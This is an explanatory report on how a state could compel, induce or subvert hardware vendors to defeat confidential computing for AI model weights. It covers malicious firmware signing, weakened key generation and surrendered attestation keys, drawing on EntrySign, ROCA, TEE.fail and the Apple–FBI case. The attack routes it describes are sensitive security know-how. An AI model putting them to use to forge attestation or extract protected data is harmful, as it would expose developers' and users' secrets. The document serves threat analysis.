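# Legal compulsion and covert subversion of hardware security vendors

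## What a chipmaker's keys protect and how a state could obtain its help

A handful of companies, among them AMD, Intel and Nvidia, design the processors behind much of the world's cloud computing, and they retain some control over those processors long after selling them. Each company holds private cryptographic keys that determine which low-level software its chips will run, and issues certificates that let a remote user tell a genuine chip from an imitation. A government that could direct the use of those keys, through a court or in secret, might read data that both the data's owner and the machine's operator believe to be out of reach. Whether it could do so depends on the country's law and on how the chips work. This section begins with the engineering because it determines what a state would ask for.

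### Firmware, signatures and the root of trust

Firmware is software that runs inside a chip or device, beneath the operating system. It starts the machine and prepares its memory. One kind, microcode, translates a processor's instructions into the steps the silicon carries out. A server contains a lot of firmware. A single system may have tens or hundreds of programmable microcontrollers, according to *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. Much of this code has more privilege than the operating system, so an attacker who replaces it can stay on the machine and copy data out.

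Chips therefore check a signature before they run firmware. The vendor signs each firmware image with a private key, and the chip verifies the signature using data fixed in it at manufacture. At power-on, code in read-only memory runs first and verifies the next piece before handing over control. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, gives the usual order after that as firmware, bootloader, operating system core, hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), and application.

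A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved this exact image. It shows nothing about what the image does. The chip will run a malicious build as readily as a good one if the right key signed it. (The check can also fail by accident: AMD disclosed a flaw in its microcode loader that could let a local administrator load malicious microcode.)

Every such chain starts at the root of trust, the part of a chip whose correctness all later checks rely on. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines these as highly reliable components that perform critical security functions. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security dictionary, reproduces an international standard's definition of it as a component that must always behave as expected because nobody can detect its misbehaviour. The second definition is more useful for the question of a vendor acting under secret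 orders.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

In an ordinary cloud, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read everything in a customer's virtual machine. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means using a TEE to protect data during processing.

In AMD's version for servers, SEV-SNP, the chip contains a small separate processor that boots before the main cores and runs its own firmware, which AMD supplies (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). This secure processor generates a different encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and can shut it down, but can read its memory only as ciphertext. Intel's equivalent is TDX. Nvidia has extended the idea to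 the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most AI computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined Intel and Nvidia system that protects model weights on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between them.

Encryption alone doesn't prove to a remote customer that any of this is happening, since the operator could run the same program on an unprotected machine and lie about it. The proof comes from attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the hardware and the code it is running. On AMD's chips, attestation works as follows.

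1. While the virtual machine loads, the secure processor folds a hash of its initial memory into a running digest. Changing one byte of measured code changes the final value.
2. On request, the secure processor writes a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the digest, the version numbers of AMD's firmware, usually an identifier unique to the chip, and 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, often a hash of a fresh public key.
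3. The secure processor signs the report with its attestation key. The chip derives this key from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture, combined with the firmware versions, so each chip has a different key for each set of versions.
4. AMD vouches for the key through a chain of certificates. A root key signs one intermediate key per processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for each chip's attestation key.
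5. The remote user fetches the certificates from AMD, follows the chain back to a saved copy of AMD's root, verifies the signature on the report, and compares the contents with the values expected.

Nvidia's procedure is similar, but according to *EnclaveX* (2026), the user's verifier also requests reference files from Nvidia and checks the GPU's driver and firmware against them. Nvidia thus provides the chip, the certificates and the reference files.

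### Why the vendor stays trusted when the cloud operator is not

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer that rents servers has to put its weights on machines it does not control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the standard solution, in which the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key in a separate key management service. The trusted execution environment (TEE) on the rented server generates a new public key and sends it to the service in an attestation report. If the report passes the service's checks, the service sends back the decryption key, encrypted with that public key so that only this TEE can read it. If this works, the cloud operator handles only encrypted data.

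The developer's customers have a similar interest, because their prompts pass through the same machines. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that nobody can use a subpoena to obtain queries from a provider that cannot read them.

All of this still requires the customer to trust the chipmaker. According to Asad and colleagues, an SEV-SNP customer must assume that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, ships firmware with no exploitable holes, and runs servers that hand out authentic certificates. They describe this as trading trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineering community's reference model by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, makes the same assumption in its general design, since a verifier appraises a device by trusting the manufacturer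 or its hardware.

In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI lists the manufacturer as a possible attacker, along with those who have "a very high power to coerce suppliers", and states that confidential computing does not protect against either. Vendors have not promised to protect against a state that controls them. The reason, according to Gloria Z, is that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid report for any software without possessing the chip.

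*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a spy agency colluding with a manufacturer could add a fake TEE to a network, but that this would not necessarily let the agency decrypt what is already running in a real one. That limit matters for some uses, but it does little to protect a developer whose key management service releases the weights' key to any TEE that passes the check, because a fake TEE that passed would receive the key too.

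### Three acts and four routes

A state that wants a chipmaker's help could want any of three acts.

The narrowest form of help is a signature on malicious firmware. The state, or the vendor on its behalf, writes a build that does something the customer would not accept, and the vendor signs it. The vendor keeps the signing key, so each new build needs a new signature from the vendor.

A state can also intervene earlier, at the design stage or in the factory, by weakening key generation so that chips leave with keys it can predict or already has. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes two ways manufacturers create keys. Some generate a key outside the chip and burn it in, so whoever generates the key can keep a copy. Others have the chip make its own key from electrical noise, which is safer only if the noise is truly random and nobody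 reads the key before the chip is sealed. Flashbots adds that a compromised key may leave no trace, unlike extra circuitry, which is physically present on the chip. This method is slow for a state because a change in production affects only chips made after it.

Surrendering keys is the broadest of the three. The vendor hands over a signing key, a key that certifies other keys, or secrets belonging to particular devices. The state can then act alone, and the vendor has no record of what it does. Vendors already store some of these secrets. For instance, AMD offers cloud providers an alternative attestation key that does not reveal which chip signed a report, and Asad and colleagues note that AMD itself maintains the seeds for those keys.

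A state could obtain any of these acts by four routes. The first is legal compulsion, an order that the vendor must obey. The second is inducement, which means obtaining the vendor's cooperation through payment, contracts, licences or favour, without an order. Contracts helped to spread Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakened standard for generating random numbers. The third is secret ownership, which lets a state direct the vendor without having to seek its cooperation. Intelligence agencies covertly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The fourth is subversion without the vendor's knowledge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the examples of altering code in the vendor's own source repository and tampering with hardware on its way to the data centre. A state may not even need access to the vendor or its shipments. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers used software alone to extract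 the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, which was enough to forge reports from the affected parts.

Legal compulsion needs dividing further, since a statute that permits one kind of demand may not permit another.

- Compelled disclosure is an order to hand over data or keys that a company already holds. A court might order a chipmaker to produce the stored seeds for one cloud provider's attestation keys.
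- Compelled assistance is an order to do something new. A court might order the same chipmaker to write firmware that copies protected memory, and to sign it.
- A capability notice is a standing order to build or keep the ability to assist; UK law calls it a technical capability notice (TCN). A government might require the chipmaker to maintain a procedure for signing official builds at short notice, before there is any target.

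Among these demands, one that imposes less on the company can do more harm. Handing over a file seems less of an imposition than writing and signing code for a state, but if the file is the signing key, the state can then sign whatever it likes, for any number of machines. And if the state has already written the firmware, compelled assistance takes the vendor only the few minutes needed to sign it, which makes it harder to argue that the order is burdensome.

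### The single-server case

One example will serve to test each law and precedent. An AI company keeps its model weights inside a TEE on a server rented from a cloud provider. A state wants validly signed firmware that loads only on that server. The request is deliberately modest, closer to a warrant for one address than to a backdoor in every chip, and it leaves few copies of the firmware for anyone to find.

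A vendor could in principle sign firmware that targets a single chip. AMD's secure processor has access to the chip's unique identifier, since it writes that identifier into attestation reports, so a signed build could check for one chip and refuse to run on any other. The vendor would not have to publish that build, because a signature check does not require publication. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential audits of AI systems, argues that an operator cannot single out a victim because vendor firmware "is identical for every user of the hardware" and nobody can vary it between deployments. This is true of an operator acting alone, who has no signing key, but the vendor distributes identical firmware only by convention.

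The company's own checks might not catch it either. *Double Blind Evals* points out that a user can reject firmware below a chosen version, which protects against old builds with known flaws. But the AMD report gives version numbers for the vendor's firmware, while its full hash covers the customer's own software. A special build with an ordinary version number could therefore produce an ordinary-looking report.

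The state would still need more than the chipmaker's signature to get the build onto the machine. The cloud provider normally installs firmware, and an update of this kind can require a restart, after which the company's virtual machine would attest again and receive the weights' key again. The state would therefore need either the provider's cooperation or an intruder in its systems. A state with that much access might prefer to attack the server physically, which ANSSI also considers outside the scope of confidential computing's protection.

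Whether the request would succeed depends partly on who holds the key and in which country the state can reach them. The weights usually pass through a CPU from one vendor and GPUs from another. In designs that decrypt the weights on the CPU before sending them to the GPU, a signature from either company might be enough. A company's headquarters, its signing equipment and the staff authorised to use that equipment may be in different places, although AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all headquartered in the United States. Gloria Z, writing about international AI treaties, thinks that depending only on vendors from a single country is probably unacceptable.

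The terms of secrecy matter as much as the order itself. A gag order, which legally bars the vendor from revealing that it received an order, may stop it from warning the AI company and may also limit which of its own engineers and lawyers can know. This affects who could notice the vendor's help: the employees who handle the signing request, the cloud technicians who install an unfamiliar image, or the customer reading a report in which every field looks normal.

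## What malicious signing, weak keys and surrendered keys would each allow

A malicious signature, a weakened key generator and a surrendered key would each give a state access to different data and make the state rely on different people. The consequences are fairly well known because chipmakers have already produced the first two effects by mistake, and researchers have produced the third by extracting keys from working machines.

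### A signature on malicious firmware

Whoever controls a processor's microcode controls what its individual instructions do. Software on the machine cannot easily detect altered microcode, because its checks run on the same processor. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in AMD's chips, CVE-2024-56161 or EntrySign, that let people without a signing key control the microcode. Solar Designer (2025) relayed Google's advisory, and later its technical details, to a public mailing list in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

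An AMD chip hashes the public key that comes with a microcode update to confirm that the key is AMD's, then uses that key to verify a signature on a hash of the update. Both steps fail if somebody can construct a different input with the same hash. AMD had used CMAC, a function normally used to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows that secret key can construct such inputs. Every chip had to contain the same CMAC key, so a leak from one would have compromised them all. The key was already public as an example in a NIST publication, Solar Designer reported, and AMD had used it from the first generation of its Zen processors to at least the fourth. Google's researchers could therefore make public keys that the chips accepted as AMD's. AMD added the fifth generation to its list of affected products in April 2025.

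As a demonstration, Google released a patch that made RDRAND, the instruction programs use to get random numbers, return 4 every time. The patch also marked each result as invalid so that correctly written software would reject it. Without that precaution, programs on the server could have built their cryptographic keys from a number the attacker already knew. A malicious signature can therefore also produce weak keys on a single machine, without any change at the factory.

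Exploiting EntrySign required administrator rights on the host, outside the customer's virtual machine. A state with a genuine signature would need the same access. AMD fixed the flaw by replacing the hash function, which prevents forged signatures but would not stop a malicious build that AMD signed itself.

Malicious firmware works only from the moment it loads, so it cannot recover a conversation that left the machine's memory before then. Model weights are more exposed than prompts because a server loads all of them again after a restart. If the model runs on a single server, the state would get all of it however late the malicious firmware arrived.

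The customer would have little evidence of a malicious build. AMD's remedy for EntrySign raised the version numbers in attestation reports, so customers could confirm that a machine had the fix. But the certificates for AMD's attestation keys identify firmware only by a whole-number security level for each component, according to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025). The chip's usual certificate would therefore cover a malicious build with the usual security levels. Microcode updates also disappear from the processor when it loses power, and the machine reloads them at each start. An operator who deleted the update file and restarted the server would leave an investigator little to examine.

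### Firmware for one chip and firmware for every chip

The number of machines that receive a malicious build affects how hard the build is to deliver and how likely someone is to find it.

On AMD's most recent server family, a build made for one chip would check that chip's random eight-byte serial number. The state would first have to learn which chip to target. Because cloud customers rent capacity rather than particular chips, it would probably need the provider to identify the machine, keep the customer's workload there and install the file. But very few people would ever handle a copy.

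With general firmware, by contrast, the vendor's normal update channel carries the build to computer makers and cloud companies, none of which has to know that anything is wrong. But outsiders can then obtain the build and analyze it, as Google's team did with AMD's update process when it found EntrySign. Even AMD's confidential fix became public before the planned disclosure, when Asus mentioned it in the notes for a motherboard update in January 2025 and Tavis Ormandy, one of the flaw's finders, raised it on the mailing list. General updates also reach computers unevenly. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) advised users in April 2026 that a complete fix still required a BIOS upgrade from their computer's maker.

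A state could combine the two by hiding code in a general release and making it activate on only one chip. The provider would then install the build without being asked to help, though the state would still need to know which chip the AI company was using. However, every other customer would have a copy of the evidence, and a check for one serial number would be hard to explain as a programming error.

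### Weak key generation

If a chip generates predictable keys, a state can work out the private keys from a distance. It then needs only the data that those keys protect, which usually means a network tap or a copy of stored files. It can also decrypt anything encrypted to those keys in the past, provided somebody kept the ciphertext. If a key is used only for signing and each session has its own temporary encryption key, the state can impersonate the owner but cannot read old traffic, unless the temporary keys came from the same faulty source.

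The best-documented accident of this kind is ROCA, a flaw in a software library on security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, described how it affected RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and its security depends on nobody being able to recover them. Finding primes is slow work for a small chip, and Infineon's library used a shortcut that Sys, in *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, calls the fast prime algorithm. Each prime p had the form

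p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed product of consecutive small primes and the chip chose only k and a at random. This form guarantees that no small prime divides p, which saves testing. It also leaves very few primes to choose from. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but M accounts for 219 of those bits, and k and a together supply only about 99 bits of randomness. The chip's random number generator worked properly, and every RSA key that the library generated still had the flaw.

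Nemec and colleagues published the processor time and money needed to recover a private key from the public key alone. A 512-bit key took two hours and about six cents. A 1,024-bit key took 97 days and $40 to $80. A 2,048-bit key, a common choice at the time, took about 141 years and $20,000 to $40,000, while recovering a 4,096-bit key remained impractical. An attacker can shorten the wait by dividing the work among many machines. *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU's institutions, put the worst case for a 2,048-bit key at 17 days on 1,000 rented servers. Researchers then found a faster method, according to SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw*.

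The discoverers had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys by October 2017 and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. SecurityWeek, counting products rather than keys, put the number affected in the millions. The keys turned up in electronic citizen documents, in software signing and in the chips that some computers use to check their own startup. An article also titled *ROCA* (2017) reported that Estonia blocked its affected national identity cards on 3 November 2017 and began replacing their certificates, with no sign at that point that anyone had exploited the cards.

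Certification did not reveal the flaw. Affected devices had held certificates under the US standard FIPS 140-2, and under the international Common Criteria scheme at a fairly demanding level, since at least 2012, but the flaw was not discovered until January 2017. The processors that protect cloud workloads have had even less scrutiny. ANSSI noted in October 2025 that no Common Criteria profile existed for TEEs that run code remotely and attest to it.

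Researchers discovered ROCA by collecting a large number of keys from smartcards and noticing a statistical pattern, without opening a chip or reading the library's code. The same pattern let anyone identify a vulnerable public key almost instantly. A state that weakened a generator on purpose would want to avoid being discovered this way and having its weak keys easily identified. It would aim for NOBUS ("nobody but us"), a weakness that only its maker can exploit. The output would look random to everyone who lacked a particular secret, as Dual_EC_DRBG's could, so statistical tests would not catch it. An ordinary fault in a random number generator might not arouse suspicion either, since honest vendors have them too. For example, AMD (2025) published a bulletin that October on a failure in RDSEED, an instruction related to RDRAND, on its Zen 5 processors.

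A change at the factory is poorly suited to targeting a single server, because it misses chips already in use and affects every chip made afterwards. But if the server did contain an altered chip, the state would need little further help. Someone who could predict the private key that the TEE generates for its exchange with the key management service, and was recording the connection, could decrypt the service's reply and then unlock any copy of the encrypted weights. This would require no unusual firmware, and every field of the attestation report would be accurate.

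### What a surrendered attestation key can do

A surrendered firmware signing key gives a state the powers of malicious signing described above. Surrendered attestation keys let it make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes what an attacker can do with one such key. The researchers used second-hand equipment costing less than $1,000 to build a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Intel's server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. By looking for repeated ciphertext while Intel's attestation software ran, the researchers recovered the machine's Provisioning Certification Key. This key certifies the attestation key that signs reports for both TDX and SGX, Intel's older TEE.

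They could use it to approve their own attestation keys and sign reports about any software on any computer. The machine they took it from had Intel's highest trust rating. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that one forged report passed at that level even though its measurements were nonsensical.

The Nvidia part of the attack required no flaw in a GPU. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and ran the work on an unprotected GPU. Against AMD, they extracted an application's signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, which is serious but not the same as taking AMD's attestation key.

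Other work has also produced forged AMD attestation reports. For example, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on the first SEV-SNP chips. The attack recovers a secret that yields a chip's attestation keys for every firmware version, so an attacker can claim the chip is running whichever version the customer demands. Installing updates therefore does not restore trust in that chip.

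The forum post also describes WireTap, a related attack on older Intel servers, in which researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and received the secret seed that its members share. An AI company's key management service would be vulnerable to the same forgery, so in the single-server case the state might not have to touch the server. It could use its own machine to obtain the key to the weights, then decrypt a copy of them taken from the provider's storage.

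It would still need that copy, plus the network access and credentials the service expects, and the cloud provider is the obvious source of all of these. According to the forum post, the protection fails only when one party has both the vendor's keys and the operator's position. That seems right for most deployments, although an operator can sometimes defeat it without the vendor's keys. A flaw that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026 let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's reports with software alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

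An attestation key does not decrypt old network traffic or the former contents of memory, but it can expose past data indirectly. If the service releases a key that also opens older files, the state can read those files too.

### Which keys the vendors hold

The TEE.fail attack required physical possession of a machine to get its key. A vendor could supply keys for many machines at once, but only the keys it holds.

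Intel is the clearest case because its own engineers have described the arrangement. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) describes two root keys in each processor. Intel keeps a copy of the first, the Provisioning Root Key, and uses it to calculate the chip's Provisioning Certification Key and issue a certificate for it. Intel could therefore in principle produce the Provisioning Certification Key, which TEE.fail extracted, without physical access to the machine. Servers with several processors generate shared keys during setup, but the shared provisioning key also reaches Intel's registration service, which needs it to issue certificates. The second root key protects data that a program stores on disk. Intel states in a support article that it generates this key at random, burns it into the chip and then removes all traces of it from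 its systems. If so, Intel could help a state impersonate a machine but could not hand over the key to files that the machine had already sealed.

Asad and colleagues write that an AMD chip's attestation keys can be computed only from its fused secrets, which no software can read. AMD nevertheless issues certificates for those keys on request, and each certificate has to contain the public half of the key. AMD does not store the certificates, and it will issue them for firmware versions it has not yet released, so that customers can prepare for an update.

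According to *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), an AMD chip makes the key by hashing a 48-byte secret a number of times that depends on the firmware version, then turning the result into a key pair. Nobody can calculate the public key without first having the private key. AMD could have recorded every possible public key at the factory, but the permitted version numbers on its early SEV-SNP chips allow more than 500 million combinations per chip. AMD much more likely keeps the secret itself, or an equivalent, and calculates keys as customers ask for them. This is an inference from how the certificate service works, not an admission by AMD.

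AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) covers the alternative attestation keys that AMD offers to cloud providers, and explicitly describes a 256-bit seed for each combination of provider and processor family. The provider obtains the key from AMD and loads it into the server, according to Roth's *crypto*, a note on a change to the Linux operating system. The server does not derive the key from its own secrets. A state that obtained one seed could therefore impersonate any server of that processor family on which the provider uses these keys.

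Nvidia certifies the keys in its GPUs, but issuing a certificate requires only the public half of a key, so the certificate does not show whether Nvidia keeps the private half. That depends on whether the key is generated inside or outside the chip, and on what Nvidia deletes afterwards.

A vendor that deleted every device secret could still surrender its firmware signing key, which it needs for as long as it issues updates, and its certificate authority, which it needs to certify new chips. Either would allow future deception. AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules, which are built to use a key without revealing it, so a state might obtain a false certificate from AMD more easily than the key itself. AMD could not disclose the keys that encrypt each virtual machine's memory, even if ordered to, because it never had them.

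Detection would fall mostly to the customer. If it compared its key management service's log with its own requests, it might find one more key release than it had requested. Some customers accept reports only from a list of chips they know. This protects against a key stolen from some other machine, but not if the vendor surrenders the secret of a chip on the list.

For a single server, then, the smallest sufficient request may be for one chip's provisioning secret, with no firmware involved. This secret is a small piece of data that Intel holds and AMD probably holds too. The table compares surrendering keys with malicious signing and weak keys.

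| Act | What the state gains | What else it needs | Reach | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on malicious firmware | Control of the processor while the build is loaded; little past data, but all the weights once they reload | Installation by the cloud operator, an intruder or a general update | One chip or every compatible chip, as the vendor and state choose | Staff who sign or install it; outside researchers if it ships generally; the customer's attestation check probably would not |
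| Weak key generation | Private keys worked out from a distance; past data too, if somebody recorded it | A network tap or copies of encrypted files | Every chip made after the change, or one machine if altered microcode does the weakening | Researchers who study many keys, if the weakness leaves a pattern; reviewers of the design |
| Surrendered keys | With a signing key, unlimited malicious builds; with attestation secrets, the ability to pass off any computer as a protected one and collect secrets sent to it | For builds, installation; for false reports, access to the customer's key service and a copy of the encrypted data | One chip, one provider's servers or a whole processor family, depending on the key | Vendor staff at the handover; afterwards, mainly a customer who audits each release of a key |

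## Whether a US court can order a company to sign code or surrender a key

US intelligence agencies can issue secret directives, but an ordinary criminal investigator who wanted a chipmaker to sign malicious firmware would probably rely on the All Writs Act, which Congress passed in 1789. The act lets federal courts issue writs, or written court orders, that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction, meaning their authority over a case, as long as the orders are also "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" (Lowell Milken Institute, *28 U.S. Code § 1651*, 2016).

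The Act fills gaps in other laws. It doesn't authorise an investigation by itself, so there must already be a case or a warrant. If the police cannot carry out a valid warrant without somebody else's help, the judge who issued it can use the Act to order that help. It is difficult to decide how much help a judge can demand.

In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write and sign software to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. The case ended before the judge ruled on Apple's objections, but the briefs contain most of the arguments that a chipmaker and the government would use against each other.

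### The New York Telephone factors

Both sides in 2016 relied on a Supreme Court decision about illegal gambling in New York City. The FBI wanted to attach pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled on a line, to two telephones. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a judge authorised this in March 1976 and ordered the telephone company to provide the information, facilities and technical assistance the FBI needed to attach them unobtrusively. The FBI had to pay for the help at prevailing rates. It needed the company to lease it a line, because the suspects would have noticed any equipment the FBI installed itself, but the company objected.

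Justice White, in *United States v. New York Telephone Co* (1977), wrote the opinion upholding the order, although only five of the nine justices joined the part about compelling the company. He considered three factors, which later courts have treated as a test:

- How closely the company was connected to the matter. The suspects were using its lines, so it was not too far removed.
- How heavy the burden was. The work was minor and the FBI paid for it. The company also used pen registers itself to detect fraud, so it could hardly find them offensive.
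- Whether the help was necessary. The FBI had no other conceivable way to get the numbers without alerting the suspects.

Even if all three factors favour the government, the judge may still refuse, because the Act says only that courts "may" issue writs.

### What the FBI wanted Apple to sign

On 2 December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife, Tashfeen Malik, killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a shootout with police later that day. The FBI found an iPhone 5C in a car Farook had used. His employer, the county health department, owned the phone and agreed to a search, and a judge had issued a warrant. But the FBI didn't know the passcode, and the latest backup it could obtain dated from 19 October.

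On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into the phone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), filed three days later, ten wrong guesses at the passcode might cause the phone to destroy the material needed to decrypt its data, and the phone imposed delays between guesses. The FBI wanted a modified operating system that would switch off the automatic erasure and remove the delays. A third function, which Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, described in a public letter, would let the FBI enter guesses electronically, so that a computer could try thousands of passcodes without anybody typing them. The software would let the FBI keep guessing until it found the passcode, but would not itself decrypt anything.

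The FBI could not install such software itself because an iPhone, like the processors described earlier, runs only code that its manufacturer has signed. Apple also kept the source code secret. Under the court's order, Apple would include the phone's unique identifier in the software so that it would load only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone and the software on its own premises while the FBI sent in guesses remotely.

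The government and Apple disagreed about how well an identifier tied to one phone would keep the special version of the operating system from being used on others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) pointed out that Apple already added an identifier to each phone's copy of the operating system before signing it. Anyone who stole the special version and altered it for another phone would invalidate the signature. Apple's brief of 15 March (Apple, 2016) quoted its engineer Erik Neuenschwander, who explained that Apple builds the same operating system for every phone of a given model and personalises only the signature. Once the special version existed, Apple, or an intruder with enough access to its systems, could adapt it for a second phone in minutes.

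Both descriptions can be true. The identifier would stop a thief who could not sign software, but Apple could still make another copy when the next court order arrived. The same is true of chip firmware that checks for one serial number.

Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government replied in a footnote that a less laborious alternative was for the FBI to modify the phone's software itself, using Apple's source code and signing key. It said it had not demanded them because it expected Apple to find this "less palatable", but that Apple could hand them over if it preferred. Elsewhere in the brief it called the source code and signature "the keys to the kingdom". Apple took the footnote as an implicit threat and called the security implications catastrophic.

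If judges counted only a company's labour as a burden, they would favour the demand for the key, which is the more dangerous one.

The court never ruled on any of this. Shortly before the hearing planned for 22 March, the government disclosed that it might have another way into the phone. GBH's *How a Gambling Case Does and Doesn't Apply to the iPhone Debate* (2016) observed that if this worked, nobody would learn how far the government could compel an unwilling company's technical help. The method did work, and *Statement of United States Attorney Eileen M. Decker* said that the government was ending the case only because a third party had helped unlock the phone. Pym withdrew her order after the government filed a status report on 28 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016).

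The government had told the court that neither it nor Apple knew of any other way to get the data. In 2018 the Justice Department's Inspector General found that FBI officials had not given Congress false testimony about the bureau's capabilities. However, the unit responsible for the phone had not asked everyone in the bureau who might have helped before the government went to court, and the head of another unit knew of an outside vendor that was already close to a solution. A judge deciding whether a company's help is necessary may therefore be relying on an agency that doesn't know what its own staff can do.

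### The government's argument and Apple's replies

The U.S. Department of Justice first argued that Apple was connected to the phone because it had written the software blocking the search, still owned it, licensed it to the phone's user, and had to approve any update before it could run. In its later brief, the government accused Apple of having "suzerainty" over its customers' phones. Apple answered that it neither owned nor possessed this phone. It contrasted its position with that of the telephone company in the 1977 case, which owned lines that suspects were still using, whereas Farook's crime was over. Apple also argued that if licensing software and supplying updates were enough to establish a connection, every manufacturer would remain connected to every product it had ever sold.

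Apple fairly pointed out that there was no ongoing crime. But it had chosen to keep real, continuing control over its devices by requiring its signature on their code, which made it hard to deny a connection to them. A chipmaker would have the same difficulty with its chips.

The parties next disputed whether writing and signing new software was the kind of assistance courts had ordered before. The government's best precedent was *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It upheld an order that made a telephone company program twelve computers to trace calls. Apple replied that this "programming" had consisted of a technician typing instructions on a teletypewriter, and that in a similar case from 1979 the work had taken less than a minute. Both telephone companies already used the tracing features themselves. The *Mountain Bell*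 court had also called its decision narrow. Apple said the earlier orders to unlock phones had required it only to use methods it already had.

Apple also argued that the government's theory had no limit. It asked whether a court could order a drug company to manufacture lethal injections, or order Apple to write an operating system that eavesdropped on its user. The government replied that the three-factor test, the need for an underlying case, and the judge's discretion would prevent abuses. These safeguards are less reassuring than a rule, because each judge would have to decide anew how much a court may demand.

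The U.S. Department of Justice assessed the burden by comparing the ten employees with Apple's workforce of more than 100,000 and its annual income of over $200 billion. It offered to pay reasonable costs. It argued that damage to a company's reputation did not count, since the court in *Mountain Bell* had ruled against a telephone company that also complained that customers would lose trust in it.

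Apple's reply concerned the risk more than the labour. The company expected repeated demands and argued that each use would make theft of the software more likely. The FBI's director, James Comey, had told Congress that he would "of course" return to court for help with other devices. Apple cited *Plum Creek*, a 1979 case in which the Ninth Circuit refused to make a timber company's employees wear monitoring equipment for a safety investigation, partly because of the risks and costs to the company. Apple also said that, unlike the telephone company in the 1977 case, which routinely used pen registers, it had never built such software and found the idea offensive. The government replied that the *Plum Creek* decision was based on immediate physical danger to workers and that a judge should not consider hypothetical future orders.

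Finally, the parties disagreed about whether Congress had already ruled out such orders. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 law, requires telephone carriers to build networks that the authorities can wiretap. Apple relied on three of its limits. CALEA does not let law enforcement agencies dictate the design of certain services and equipment. It exempts "information services", which Apple said included its messaging and mail. And even a carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. While Congress was considering the bill, a senator asked FBI director Louis Freeh about encrypted messages, and Freeh replied that if the messages were encrypted, "that is my problem".

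The government replied that CALEA covered live communications on carriers' networks and did not mention data stored on a phone. The design clause says only that "this subchapter" does not authorise agencies to impose designs, so it could not take away a power courts had under a different law. The government seems to have been right about the clause's wording. Apple's stronger argument was that the FBI had sought wider powers for years and Congress had declined to grant them. The government answered that a legislature may do nothing for many reasons, including a belief that existing law is sufficient.

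### Whether code is speech

Apple also objected under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people say things they don't believe. Courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, and Apple argued that writing an operating system involves many expressive choices. It said that its existing software reflected its public position on privacy, and that the order would make it write software that expressed the opposite view. Apple added that it would have to sign the result, "thereby endorsing code that it deems dangerous".

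The U.S. Department of Justice replied that the order regulated what the software did and left Apple free to choose its own comments and variable names. It added that nobody outside Apple would read the code, and that the legal system routinely compels speech, for example from witnesses. The government's closest precedent was *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court considered a law requiring law schools to help military recruiters as they helped other employers. The Court found that the law mainly regulated conduct and that any compelled speech was incidental.

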